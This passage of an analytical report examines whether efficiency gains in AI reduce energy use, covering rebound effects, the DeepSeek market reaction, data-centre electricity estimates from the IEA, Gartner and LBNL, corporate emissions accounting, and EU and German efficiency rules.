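Developers and their customers can also use savings after training, by having a model do more work on each task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models, but that much of the progress on benchmarks came from using more expensive models.

Requests have grown longer over the same period. Aubakirova and colleagues report that the average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 between early 2024 and late 2025, and the average reply from about 150 to 400. Total tokens per request rose about 2.2-fold a year. If customers had kept using models of the same ability, the cost of a request would still have fallen by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Longer requests therefore offset only part of the saving, and the move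 to more capable models offset much of the rest.

Most of the growth in prompt length came from a change in what people use the models for. Programming requests often contain more than 20,000 tokens of existing code, and programming's share of all tokens grew from about 11% in early 2025 to over half by the end of the year. Prompts for other purposes hardly got longer. Over the same year, reasoning models' share of all tokens rose from almost nothing to more than half. These averages probably understate the growth in tokens per task, because an agent, a program that works through a job step by step, may send dozens of requests per task.

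The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that software and hardware advances have cut the energy per AI task at least tenfold a year. It estimates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. But video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text generation.

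A small shift toward queries that use more energy can cancel a tenfold efficiency gain. Suppose a company at first handles only simple queries, and over a year the energy needed for every kind of task falls to a tenth. If 0.9% of its queries are now agent tasks that use 1,000 times as much energy as a simple query, the average energy per query returns to its original level. For tasks that use 100 times as much, the share needed is 9%.

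Energy per query has gone up, but whether this counts as a lost saving depends on what the agent replaces. An agent that fixes a fault in a program may do the work of a hundred chat queries and several hours of a programmer's time. A query can now produce something quite different from a chat reply, and nobody has good figures for energy per finished piece of work.

Reasoning has also given developers a new way to spend compute on training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. Amodei wrote in early 2025 that spending $1 million on this stage instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were racing to spend hundreds of millions and then billions. As Wiesner and colleagues point out, developers can use a second model to grade the attempts, so a shortage of human-written text or human graders no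 longer limits this training. The cost of compute still limits it, so cheaper compute directly allows more of it.

### DeepSeek and the forecast of falling chip demand

In January 2025 many investors bet that efficiency would reduce the demand for computing. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had reported training its V3 model for less than $6 million, and on 20 January it released R1, a reasoning model that the company described as 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1. A week later Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, a one-day record on Wall Street (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). Shares in the power companies Vistra and Constellation Energy fell by 28% and 21%. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at an investment firm, said that DeepSeek could mean less demand for chips, power generation and large data centres.

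Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied the same day that the Jevons paradox had struck again: "As AI gets more efficient and accessible, we will see its use skyrocket". Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) points out that Microsoft had invested tens of billions of dollars in infrastructure whose value was now in doubt, and that Jevons's reasoning allows the use of chips to rise or fall. On an earnings call soon afterwards, quoted by Barchart, Nadella said that price-performance in inference typically more than doubled with each generation of hardware and improved more than tenfold with each generation of models.

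Chip demand has kept growing. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

This clearly shows that the investors who sold were wrong, but it is only weak support for Nadella. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had raised its spending plan to $65 billion, and OpenAI and its partners had announced the $500 billion Stargate project, before the shares fell. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) cites growth in capital spending of about 72% a year since the second quarter of 2023, almost the same as the rate expected for 2026. If cheap models had greatly increased demand, spending growth should have sped up after January 2025,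 but on these figures it mostly continued at its earlier rate.

Amodei suggests one reason why so little changed. Assuming that training costs fall 4-fold a year, he expected a model as good as the leading American ones to cost three or four times less after a year. V3 was somewhat weaker than those models, so he thought a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. If he is right, developers had already planned for an improvement of this size, and the surprise was that a Chinese company had made it. The case would then not show how companies respond to an efficiency gain they didn't expect.

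### When capacity is sold out

A shortage of capacity can cancel a saving even if no customer responds to a lower price. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* gives a formula for the output of a data centre. Leaving out a factor for idle time, it is:

Tokens per second = the smaller of (compute available ÷ compute per token) and (power available ÷ energy per token)

Take a site that produces 2 million tokens a second at 3.5 joules each, which draws 7 megawatts (MW). What an efficiency gain does to its electricity use depends on what was holding output back:

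| What limits the site | After software halves both compute and energy per token | After a change that halves only energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from customers | 2 million tokens, 3.5 MW | 2 million tokens, 3.5 MW |
| Number of chips | 4 million tokens, 7 MW | 2 million tokens, 3.5 MW |
| Grid connection, with spare chips | 4 million tokens, 7 MW | 4 million tokens, 7 MW |

A site with too few customers halves its electricity use whether an improvement makes its chips faster or only reduces the energy they use. A site short of chips also uses less electricity if the improvement saves energy without making the chips faster, because it gains no extra capacity to sell. In all other cases, sites use as much electricity as before.

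According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026), demand for AI chips continues "to outstrip supply". The IEA reports waits for grid connections and a shortage of the high-speed memory used in AI chips, and expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Under these constraints, AI's electricity use over the next year or two depends mainly on how many chips manufacturers can make and how many data centres companies can connect to the grid.

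Efficiency can still affect how much companies build next. At 3.5 joules per token, computers drawing one megawatt all year produce about 9 trillion tokens, worth $18 million at $2 per million tokens. Halving the energy per token doubles that income to $36 million if the price holds, which makes a second data centre more attractive. If competition halves the price as well, the income and the incentive to build stay the same. Prices are more likely to hold while customers are queuing, so a shortage strengthens the case for expansion as well as cancelling the immediate saving.

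The supply of chips also limits how long the largest companies can keep expanding their compute at the present rate. Compute per leading run has grown 5-fold a year while sales of new compute have grown 2.5-fold, so the share of the world's new compute that one run takes has doubled every year. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world total because other companies still use much of the compute. Some of their growth has come from taking a larger share of the supply. Once they hold most of it, they can grow only as fast as total production.

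### Whether growth would have happened anyway

The main objection to blaming efficiency for the growth is that money and rivalry were enough to produce it. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Its spending rose about 90-fold, while compute per dollar improved three- to fourfold. Investors were funding a race between companies that each feared falling behind, and it might have gone much the same way with less efficient chips.

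The efficiency gains did not necessarily save electricity. Koomey and Masanet's argument that each gain saves power assumes that companies would have done the same work with or without it. That is true of a company that needs a fixed number of documents translated, but not of one that has decided to spend $10 billion on compute this year. A better chip changes what the second company gets for its money but hardly changes the electricity it uses. Amodei's account fits this fixed budget much better, because he expected laboratories to apply DeepSeek's methods to models costing billions and still spend the billions.

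The critics need the stronger claim that efficiency brought in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. This is plausible for inference. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, or 25- to 100-fold in two years. Probably few of today's coding agents would find customers at 25 times their current price, and without those customers, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had less revenue and probably less funding. The claim is harder to support for training, because developers raised their training budgets long before the models earned much.

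A tightening of credit would help to show whether money or efficiency is the main cause of the growth in compute. The IEA warns that data-centre growth now depends on capital markets and on expectations about AI's profits. If lenders withdrew and compute stopped growing while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, money would look like the main cause. If companies kept expanding with the revenue from cheaper models, that would point to efficiency.

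Data on individual developers would allow a finer test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Researchers could compare these figures before and after one developer makes a large efficiency gain that its rivals don't yet have. If that developer then orders more chips than its earlier plans and its rivals' growth would predict, the gain probably caused the extra orders. This test would be difficult because companies keep such gains secret, and rivals often find or copy them within months.

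The end of the chip shortage should provide another test of where the savings go. While chips are scarce, a company that halves the compute per answer will always find more work for its machines. When chips are plentiful, its purchases will show whether it uses the savings to order fewer chips.

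## What has happened to total electricity use and emissions

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, despite a shortage of chips. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts their worldwide use at about 485 TWh, up from 415. Growth averaged 12% a year over the previous five years, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, which implies about 235 TWh in 2019. Use has therefore roughly doubled in six years, after barely rising between 2010 and 2018. Total electricity use worldwide grew by 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

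### Why published totals differ

Besides the IEA, two organisations publish widely quoted estimates. Gartner (2026), a business research firm, covers the world. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory covers the United States in its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The table gives electricity use in TWh. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from published growth rates.

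| Source | Covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World | 415 | 485 | | 950 |
| Gartner | World | 387* | 447 | 565 | Over 1,200 |
| Smith and colleagues | United States | 192 | 234* | 302* | 649 |

Gartner forecasts 26% growth to 565 TWh in 2026, starting from a lower 2025 estimate than the IEA's 485 TWh. News reports sometimes compare Gartner's 2026 forecast with the IEA's 2025 figure, which gives growth of 16%.

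The gap between Gartner's and the IEA's forecasts is wider for 2030. In November 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast 980 TWh for that year, close to the IEA's figure, but seven months later it raised the forecast to more than 1,200. The IEA kept its central projection because shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections limit how fast companies can build. It cites an estimate that memory production can support at most 25 gigawatts (GW) of new AI servers a year through 2027. In the IEA's high "Lift-Off" case, suppliers overcome these shortages and electricity use triples between 2024 and 2030, which would be about 1,250 TWh, close to Gartner's main forecast.

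The American forecast is harder to reconcile with the IEA's. Its figure of 649 TWh for data centres in the United States in 2030 is two-thirds of the IEA's world total. In 2025 the IEA forecast about 430 TWh for the country in the same year. Both organisations count servers and multiply by the power each one draws, and Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about future shipments. They also assume that all custom AI chips, such as those Google and Amazon design, go to American data centres, although Google uses some of its chips in Asia and Europe. Assuming 15% fewer shipments of all AI chips lowers their forecast only to 578 TWh.

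Companies add to the confusion by announcing capacity in gigawatts instead of electricity use. Gartner puts the power demand of the world's data centres at 104 GW in 2025. If they ran at that level all year, they would use 911 TWh, twice Gartner's estimate of their actual use. Smith and colleagues likewise assume that data centres use about half of their grid connection capacity on average, because operators need spare capacity.

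### AI servers and the rest

Gartner's breakdown shows where the growth came from, again in TWh:

| | 2024* | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional servers | 191 | 193 | 195 | 200 |
| AI servers | 52 | 95 | 175 | 258 |
| Cooling and other equipment | 144 | 159 | 195 | 243 |
| Total | 387 | 447 | 565 | 702 |

AI servers accounted for 43 of the 60 TWh added in 2025, and cooling and other equipment accounted for most of the rest. Electricity use by conventional servers grew by less than 1%, about as slowly as total use did before 2018. Efficiency gains may still be keeping pace with demand for ordinary computing, or companies may have moved some of that work to AI servers.

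The IEA counts "AI-focused data centres", meaning whole buildings with many AI chips, including their cooling. It expects their electricity use to more than triple to 465 TWh by 2030, so they used at most about 155 TWh in 2025. Adding a proportional share of the electricity for cooling and other equipment to Gartner's figure for AI servers gives a similar total, 147 TWh. Their growth figures for 2025 differ more, with the IEA reporting 50% and Gartner reporting 84% for the servers alone.

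Chatbots use little of this electricity. Even answering every internet search with AI would use only 4 TWh a year by the IEA's estimate, under 3% of the AI-focused share. Training, video generation, software agents and business uses must account for most of the rest, but the companies that publish energy per query haven't published a breakdown. Google's 33-fold improvement in the energy efficiency of its median text prompt is therefore weak evidence about the total, which would hardly fall even if text queries used no electricity.

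### More computation, less energy for each operation

The IEA estimates that leading AI chips have improved their performance per watt by 30 to 40% a year over the past decade. If the chips in use improved at the same rate, the growth in electricity implies how much computation grew:

| 2025 compared with 2024 | Electricity | Operations per unit of electricity | Implied computation |
|---|---|---|---|
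| AI-focused data centres (IEA) | 1.5 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times | About 2 times |
| AI servers (Gartner) | 1.84 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 2.4 to 2.6 times |

The second row is close to Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year. Both rows are approximate, because data centres keep older chips running for years and a chip's efficiency depends on how heavily it is used.

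Electricity use also grew more slowly than user numbers and revenue. The IEA notes that major model providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. Given the 50% growth in electricity use at AI-focused data centres, electricity use halved per user and fell by 70% per dollar of revenue. Those data centres also do other work, so these figures indicate only the direction of change.

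More efficient cooling and power supply made a much smaller difference. Smith and colleagues estimate that average PUE in the United States improved from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024. Without that improvement, American data centres would have used about 205 TWh in 2024 instead of 192. They also cite estimates that the total was only 60 to 80 TWh around 2017.

Every estimate above shows data centres' electricity use rising in recent years, so efficiency gains have not been enough to hold it steady. AI accounts for most of the recent growth. As Smith and colleagues write, growing demand for computation has "more than offset" those gains.

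The IEA goes further and says that efficiency gains are "fuelling broader adoption", which it calls the Jevons paradox. It doesn't estimate how much of the growth they caused, and these totals, like those for 2010 to 2018, can't measure rebound. At AI-focused data centres, better chips saved about 50 TWh in 2025 if companies would have doubled their computation even with the old chips, but nothing if they would have increased it by only 50%.

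### How far efficiency moves the forecasts

The IEA's four cases separate assumptions about efficiency from those about demand. The 2035 figures come from Spencer, Singh and colleagues (2025), who led the agency's first report on AI. In its 2026 update, the agency left the two lower cases largely unchanged and warned that electricity use after 2030 could be higher still.

| Case | Assumption | Data centres in 2035 (TWh) |
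|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | Slower adoption of AI, less investment, local delays | 700 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand as the Base Case, leaner models and equipment | 970 |
| Base | Current trends and shortages | 1,200 |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption, shortages resolved | 1,700 |

Extra efficiency lowers data centres' projected electricity use in 2035 by 19%, while weaker or stronger demand lowers or raises it by about 42%. Even in the High Efficiency case, data centres use twice as much electricity in 2035 as in 2025. That case assumes no rebound, since it holds demand for digital services at the Base Case level. A 50% rebound would cut the saving from 230 TWh to 115 TWh.

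The comparison understates what efficiency contributes, because the Base Case already includes large improvements. If AI chips become 30% more efficient each year until 2030, doing the same computation on 2025's chips would take about 3.7 times as much electricity, and AI-focused data centres would need about 1,700 TWh in 2030 instead of 465. Companies could not build or power that many data centres in five years, so without the efficiency gains they would have to do less computation. Subtracting 465 from 1,700 would therefore greatly exaggerate the electricity saved.

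Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested similar assumptions by adding AI to a long-term model of American energy use and the climate. They found that electricity use does not rise in proportion to AI services, and that the outcome depends on how efficiency changes over time and how strongly demand responds.

Smith and colleagues found that their forecast depends more on how operators run servers than on most of their other assumptions. The main forecast assumes that inference servers will run at only 20% of their maximum in 2030, because operators need enough machines for the busiest hours. It also assumes that idle AI servers draw 20% of their rated power. Raising both figures to 30% adds 133 TWh, more than any other single change they tried. Combining all the uncertainties gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

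Keeping servers busier can raise total electricity use. Suppose a server draws 80 units of power when busy and 20 when idle, and is busy 20% of the time. It averages 32 units and uses half of its electricity while idle. If new customers keep it busy 30% of the time, it averages 38 units. It does 50% more work for 19% more electricity, so energy per operation falls by about a fifth while total use goes up. Total use would have fallen if the operator had done the original work on fewer servers.

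### Two ways to count a company's emissions

Companies divide their emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers fuel they burn themselves, scope 2 mainly covers electricity they buy, and scope 3 covers their suppliers and other indirect sources. Companies can calculate scope 2 by the location-based or the market-based method, and only the market-based method gives credit for clean electricity they buy.

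The gap between them can be very wide. The table gives scope 2 emissions in millions of tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Microsoft's figures come from its *2025 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2025), and those for Alphabet, Google's parent company, come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*.

| Company and year | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, fiscal 2020 | 4.3 | 0.46 |
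| Microsoft, fiscal 2024 | 10.0 | 0.26 |
| Alphabet, 2025 | 15.1 | 2.8 |

Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, Microsoft's electricity emissions more than doubled on the location-based measure, which uses the average emissions of local grids, but fell by 43% on the market-based measure, which accounts for purchases of clean power. Alphabet's total emissions for 2025, including suppliers, were 18.8 million tonnes using the market-based figure for electricity and 31.2 million using the location-based one.

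Google's operational emissions fell by 2% in 2025 even though its data centres used 38% more electricity. Dividing Alphabet's market-based scope 2 emissions by its energy use gives about 64 grams per kWh, down from the 94 Google reported for 2024. The location-based figure is about 344 grams, almost the same as in 2024. So the fall came from Google's energy purchases, since the grids that supplied its machines were no cleaner on average.

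Those purchases cut Alphabet's reported electricity emissions by 93% in North America, from 11.7 million tonnes to 0.8 million, but by only 16% in Asia and the Pacific. As a result, Alphabet still reported 2.8 million tonnes worldwide, even though it matched 100% of its annual electricity use with renewable energy.

Annual matching also doesn't account for when the electricity is generated. Suppose a data centre uses 100 MWh by day and 100 MWh by night, and its owner buys 200 MWh from a solar farm. The annual match is 100%, but at night the data centre runs on whatever else the grid supplies. Google also tracks how much of its data centres' electricity is carbon-free, and S&P Global reports that this share fell from 66% in 2024 to 65% in 2025.

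Market-based accounts can also leave some emissions uncounted. For example, a grid might supply 40 MWh of wind power and 60 MWh of gas power, with gas emitting 0.4 tonnes per MWh. One company uses 40 MWh, buys the rights to all the wind power and reports zero emissions. The other customers use 60 MWh and report the grid average, which still includes the wind, so they report 14.4 tonnes even though the gas plants emitted 24. Alphabet says in its accounting notes that this double counting is possible in regions outside Europe, which lack published figures that exclude clean power already claimed by other buyers.

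Microsoft's fiscal 2025 figures show how much reported emissions depend on which certificates a company buys. That year, Microsoft paused its purchases of "unbundled" certificates, which companies sell separately from the electricity and which, in Microsoft's case, came from existing renewable plants. ESG Dive reports that its market-based scope 2 emissions jumped from 0.26 million tonnes to nearly 2.7 million, and its total emissions rose by 25% to 20.3 million. Electricity use grew much less than scope 2 emissions, by 24% to 37 TWh, according to Changemakr's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*. If scope 2 emissions had stayed at their earlier level, total emissions would have risen by about 10%.

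Outsiders know less about Amazon's electricity use. The IEA estimates that Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, 20% more than in 2023, but it had to infer Amazon's share from figures on water use. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon's emissions rose 16% and compares this with a 25% rise in Google's supply-chain emissions. Meta's reported emissions also depend on the accounting method, and those from training Llama 3.3 are close to zero under market-based accounting.

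Companies also publish estimates of the emissions they have avoided. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) puts these at 58 million tonnes in 2025, three times what Alphabet reported emitting, and credits efficient hardware, better software and clean energy. The calculation compares actual emissions with those in a scenario where Google took none of these steps. If that scenario has Google doing the same amount of computing on less efficient machines, the calculation assumes no rebound, meaning that greater efficiency did not lead Google to do more computing.

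### Clean-power contracts and new gas plants

Technology companies signed around 40% of the world's corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. The IEA reports that data-centre companies' renewable contracts now cover the equivalent of almost half the sector's electricity use. These contracts can cut emissions if they help a developer finance a wind or solar farm that would not otherwise exist. But a contract signed today may not deliver any power for years. Microsoft has contracts for 40 GW of clean power, of which 19 GW is online, according to Quartz. S&P Global (2026) reports that about half of Microsoft's contracted capacity is still in the planning stages, which keeps the company reliant on fuel-burning plants for longer.

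The same distinction applies to nuclear power. Microsoft's contract with Constellation would bring back an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island, with a restart planned for 2027. Amazon's contract for up to 1,920 megawatts is for power from the Susquehanna plant, which is already running, so it mostly moves low-carbon electricity from other customers to Amazon. Plans for small modular reactors, a new factory-built design, grew from 25 GW to 45 GW in about a year, but the IEA doesn't expect the first to start before about 2030.

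The IEA expects gas-fired generation for data centres to more than double to about 340 TWh by 2030, almost as much as the 360 TWh from renewables. Coal, mainly in China, would supply about a fifth of data centres' electricity. By 2035 the IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes, while their electricity use grows about 2.5-fold in its Base Case. Cleaner power would therefore offset only part of the growth.

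Some developers are building their own gas plants because a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Companies have announced or started more than 100 GW of gas capacity on data-centre sites, nearly all in the United States, though only 5.6 GW is under construction. The IEA used satellite images to follow 50 GW of these projects and found that 75% of the capacity had not reached site preparation by February 2026, down from nearly 90% a year earlier. It thinks 15 to 27 GW may power data centres by 2030.

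Gas turbines with 15 to 27 GW of capacity could emit roughly 27 to 64 million tonnes of CO2 a year. A site that depends on its own turbines needs 30 to 70% more capacity than its demand, so these turbines could serve roughly 9 to 21 GW of data centres. At the 70% load the IEA assumes, the data centres would use about 55 to 125 TWh a year, and turbines with an efficiency of 40% emit about 500 grams per kWh. Even 27 million tonnes is almost ten times Alphabet's market-based emissions. The net increase would be smaller, because some of this gas would replace power from the grid. When the data-centre operator owns the turbines, the emissions fall under scope 1, which contracts for clean electricity do not reduce.

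These plants also show that high electricity prices do little to discourage the largest developers, who are willing to pay more to open sooner. The IEA estimates that on-site power costs $180 to $220 per MWh when turbines are available 85% of the time, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power.

### The totals in proportion

Data centres used slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use about 3%, or 950 TWh, in 2030. By the IEA's conversion, 950 TWh is about 0.8% of the world's final consumption of energy of all kinds. Data centres would account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity use between 2025 and 2030, and they would cause about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035.

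AI could affect energy use more through the wider economy than through its own data centres. The IEA estimates that if AI raises economic growth, world energy demand in 2035 could be 1 to 4% higher than otherwise. It also finds that energy policy and technology matter much more than this extra growth. Emissions will therefore depend far more on changes in the world's power stations, cars and factories than on the efficiency of AI models.

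Regional shares are much larger. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres used 4.7% of American electricity in 2024 and will use 11.8% in 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3%. In their main forecast, data centres account for a third of the growth in American electricity use from 2024 to 2030. According to The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*, the IEA puts the share at about 7% already and attributes about half of the growth in 2025 to data centres. Smith and colleagues' estimate for 2025 would be less than 6%, so even the 2025 share is uncertain.

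Data centres use 20 to 30% of the electricity in some of the states and cities where they cluster. In Texas, requests to connect large users to the grid, mostly data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's highest recorded demand is 85 GW. Developers will drop many of these projects, and the IEA warns against treating such queues as forecasts. But the grid operator has to study the requests and plan new lines and power stations without knowing which projects will go ahead.

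## What current rules and pledges control

Most rules on the energy use of AI and data centres require companies to record figures or to meet a ratio, such as a maximum PUE. A few limit a total, but they apply to new grid connections or power station emissions, and none covers all the electricity AI uses. The table lists the main measures in late 2026.

| Measure | What it acts on | Who must comply | Threshold or limit | Status |
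|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disclosure | Developers of general-purpose models | About 10²³ FPO of training compute | In force since August 2025 |
| EU data-centre reporting | Disclosure | Data-centre operators | 500 kW of computing equipment | In force since 2024 |
| AI Energy Score | Disclosure | Nobody | None | Running since February 2025 |
| EU data-centre label | Ratios, disclosure only | Data-centre operators | 500 kW | First labels due August 2027 |
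| German Energy Efficiency Act | Ratios | Data-centre operators | 300 kW; PUE of 1.2 for new sites | In force, looser bill in parliament in autumn 2026 |
| Irish connection policy | New capacity | New data centres | Conditions on each connection | Since 2021, revised in 2025 |
| Dutch planning rule | New capacity | Very large new data centres | Over 10 hectares and 70 MW | Since 2022 |
| EU emissions trading | Total emissions | Power stations and heavy industry | 20 MW of fuel input | Since 2005 |
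| Coalition for Sustainable AI | Standards and research | Nobody | None | Formed February 2025 |
| Net-zero targets | Emissions after offsets | Nobody, companies set their own | Zero | Mostly 2030 to 2040 |

### Disclosure

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. The European Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at 10²³ FPO of training compute. At the efficiency AI21 Labs reported in 2024, a run of that size uses about 100 to 130 MWh. Developers who don't know a model's energy consumption may estimate it from the compute. On the form attached to the EU's code of practice, developers report training energy in MWh, but for inference they report only the FPO the model needs in a benchmark test, which is close to what Green AI recommended.

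Developers must show this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it, and most open models are exempt. The requirement doesn't limit energy use, so a developer whose next model takes ten times as much electricity to train can comply by recording the higher figure.

The European Commission separately requires data centre operators with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report energy and water figures to a European database. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, the first reports were due in September 2024, the second in May 2025, and then annually. The law firm adds that operators have worried about revealing commercially sensitive information. The public sees only combined figures on the Commission's dashboard, so a town cannot look up the figures for a nearby data centre.

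Germany publishes figures for individual sites in a register that opened in August 2026. Burtscher (2026), in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, a critical article on the German government's plans, counts 319 data centres that reported by name and 166 that reported anonymously, out of an estimated 2,000. The true reporting rate is probably higher, because the estimate of 2,000 includes sites from 100 kW, while MyBusinessFuture's *EnEfG and AI Power* gives 300 kW as the law's threshold. Operators may also publish on their own websites or on a notice outside the building. Spot checks of the websites of operators missing from the register found no figures.

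Hugging Face and several partners launched the AI Energy Score in February 2025. It rates models from one to five stars by the energy they use on a standard task. Participation is voluntary, and a model's rating does not change if people use it more.

### Ratios

Germany has the most detailed efficiency limits for data centres. The Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 sets maximum PUEs as annual averages. In June 2026 the government approved a bill that would relax several of its requirements, which Gleiss Lutz's *Data centre update* compares:

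| Requirement | Current law | Bill of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PUE, sites opened before July 2026 | 1.5 from July 2027, 1.3 from July 2030 | 1.6, then 1.4 |
| PUE, newer sites | 1.2 within two years of opening | 1.2 within four years |
| Renewable electricity | 50% now, 100% from January 2027 | 100% from January 2030 |
| Waste heat reused, new sites | 10%, rising to 20% from July 2028 | Same, with more exemptions |

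Germany's bill to amend its Energy Efficiency Act (EnefG) raises the size at which the law starts to apply (Langer, *EnefG Amendment Eases Data Center Efficiency Rules*, 2026). The government marked the bill as urgent because Germany had missed an EU deadline and faced possible fines (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie*, 2026). Environmental groups and industry disagreed sharply before a committee hearing on 5 October (Oder, *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz*, 2026). The industry association Bitkom (2026) wanted more workable rules, harmonised across Europe. Burtscher expected parliament to pass the bill in November.

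An April draft of the bill would have judged new sites by the PUE their designers calculated instead of the PUE they achieved in use. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, objected, and the government dropped the change before approving the bill.

The register offers some evidence on whether the limits are realistic. About a third of the data centres already meet the future PUE requirements, according to the German environment agency, and Burtscher reports that another third are above 1.5. The share of inefficient sites may be larger, because operators with poor figures have more reason not to report. The figures support the case for a limit, since cutting a site's PUE from 1.8 to 1.3 saves 28% of its electricity and other operators have shown that it is possible. They don't show that the law caused the good results, because efficient cooling also saves operators money.

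The dispute over the bill concerns a fairly small amount of electricity. Raising the 2030 PUE limit for existing sites from 1.3 to 1.4 lets them use 7.7% more electricity for the same computing. German data centres use about 21 TWh a year, so the change could add at most about 1.6 TWh. The government also wants to double the country's computing capacity, from about 2 GW to more than 4 GW by 2030. If the computers in today's data centres use 15 TWh, a second set used as heavily in new buildings with a PUE of 1.2 would add 18 TWh, about eleven times as much. *Studie*, a press release by the campaign group Umweltinstitut München, cites research by the Fraunhofer institute ISI to warn that looser standards could raise electricity demand massively, but the change in PUE limits alone could not do that.

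The EU is moving more slowly towards similar rules. Under the July draft described in Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), each data centre of at least 500 kW will receive a grade from A to G for PUE and another for water. A PUE of 1.15 or less earns an A, and a PUE above 1.90 earns a G. In that draft, the label is voluntary only for smaller sites and those still in planning or construction, although Burtscher calls it voluntary. The draft sets no minimum grade.

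The water grade runs from 0.10 litres per kWh or less (A) to more than 1.00 (G). It covers only water used on site, which was about a tenth of the total in the Microsoft figures given earlier. Power plants used the rest. A data centre can therefore earn an A for water even if the power plants that supply it use a lot of water.

A political dispute over nuclear power has already shaped the label. The Commission postponed it in June because of the dispute, according to *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* (Giordano and Pollet, 2026), and the July draft added nuclear as a low-emission source alongside renewables. The Commission published the final text, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), on 21 September. That started two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and member states, according to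 *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

Minimum standards are further off. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) schedules the end of the public consultation for 14 December and a proposal for the second quarter of 2027. The 24-month study meant to support that proposal began in early 2026, so it will finish after the proposal is due.

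### How a site can meet a PUE limit while its electricity use doubles

Because PUE is a ratio, it can stay the same or improve while a data centre's total electricity use grows. Suppose a German data centre opened in 2020 with many empty racks, and its owner then installs better cooling and fills the racks with AI servers. The table also shows a second site, opened in 2027, where better software cuts the computers' electricity use by a fifth but the cooling system's use falls by only a tenth. All figures are in gigawatt-hours a year.

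| | Computers | Cooling and other | Total | PUE | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older site before | 52 | 26 | 78 | 1.50 | 1.3 | Fails |
| Older site after | 120 | 36 | 156 | 1.30 | 1.3 | Passes |
| Newer site before | 100 | 20 | 120 | 1.20 | 1.2 | Passes |
| Newer site after | 80 | 18 | 98 | 1.23 | 1.2 | Fails |

The older site doubles its electricity use and now meets the 2030 limit, which it broke before. It also reaches class C on the EU label, under the thresholds in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026). The newer site breaks the law even though it cuts its electricity use by 18%.

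A known weakness of PUE is that it doesn't show whether the computers are doing useful work. An idle server drawing 100 watts counts the same as a busy one drawing the same power. Gleiss Lutz also points out that operators who rent out space often cannot control how efficient their customers' computers are or how hard they run.

The older site's PUE improved. At its old PUE of 1.50, the enlarged site would have used 180 GWh instead of 156, so the better cooling saved 24 GWh if the owner would have added the AI servers anyway. The limit worked as legislators intended, but they did not design it to control how many servers the owner installs.

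### Limits on new capacity and on emissions

Rules on grid connections and building permits come closest to limiting how much computing a place can host. Luccioni and colleagues report that Ireland and the Netherlands have stopped new data centres in certain regions.

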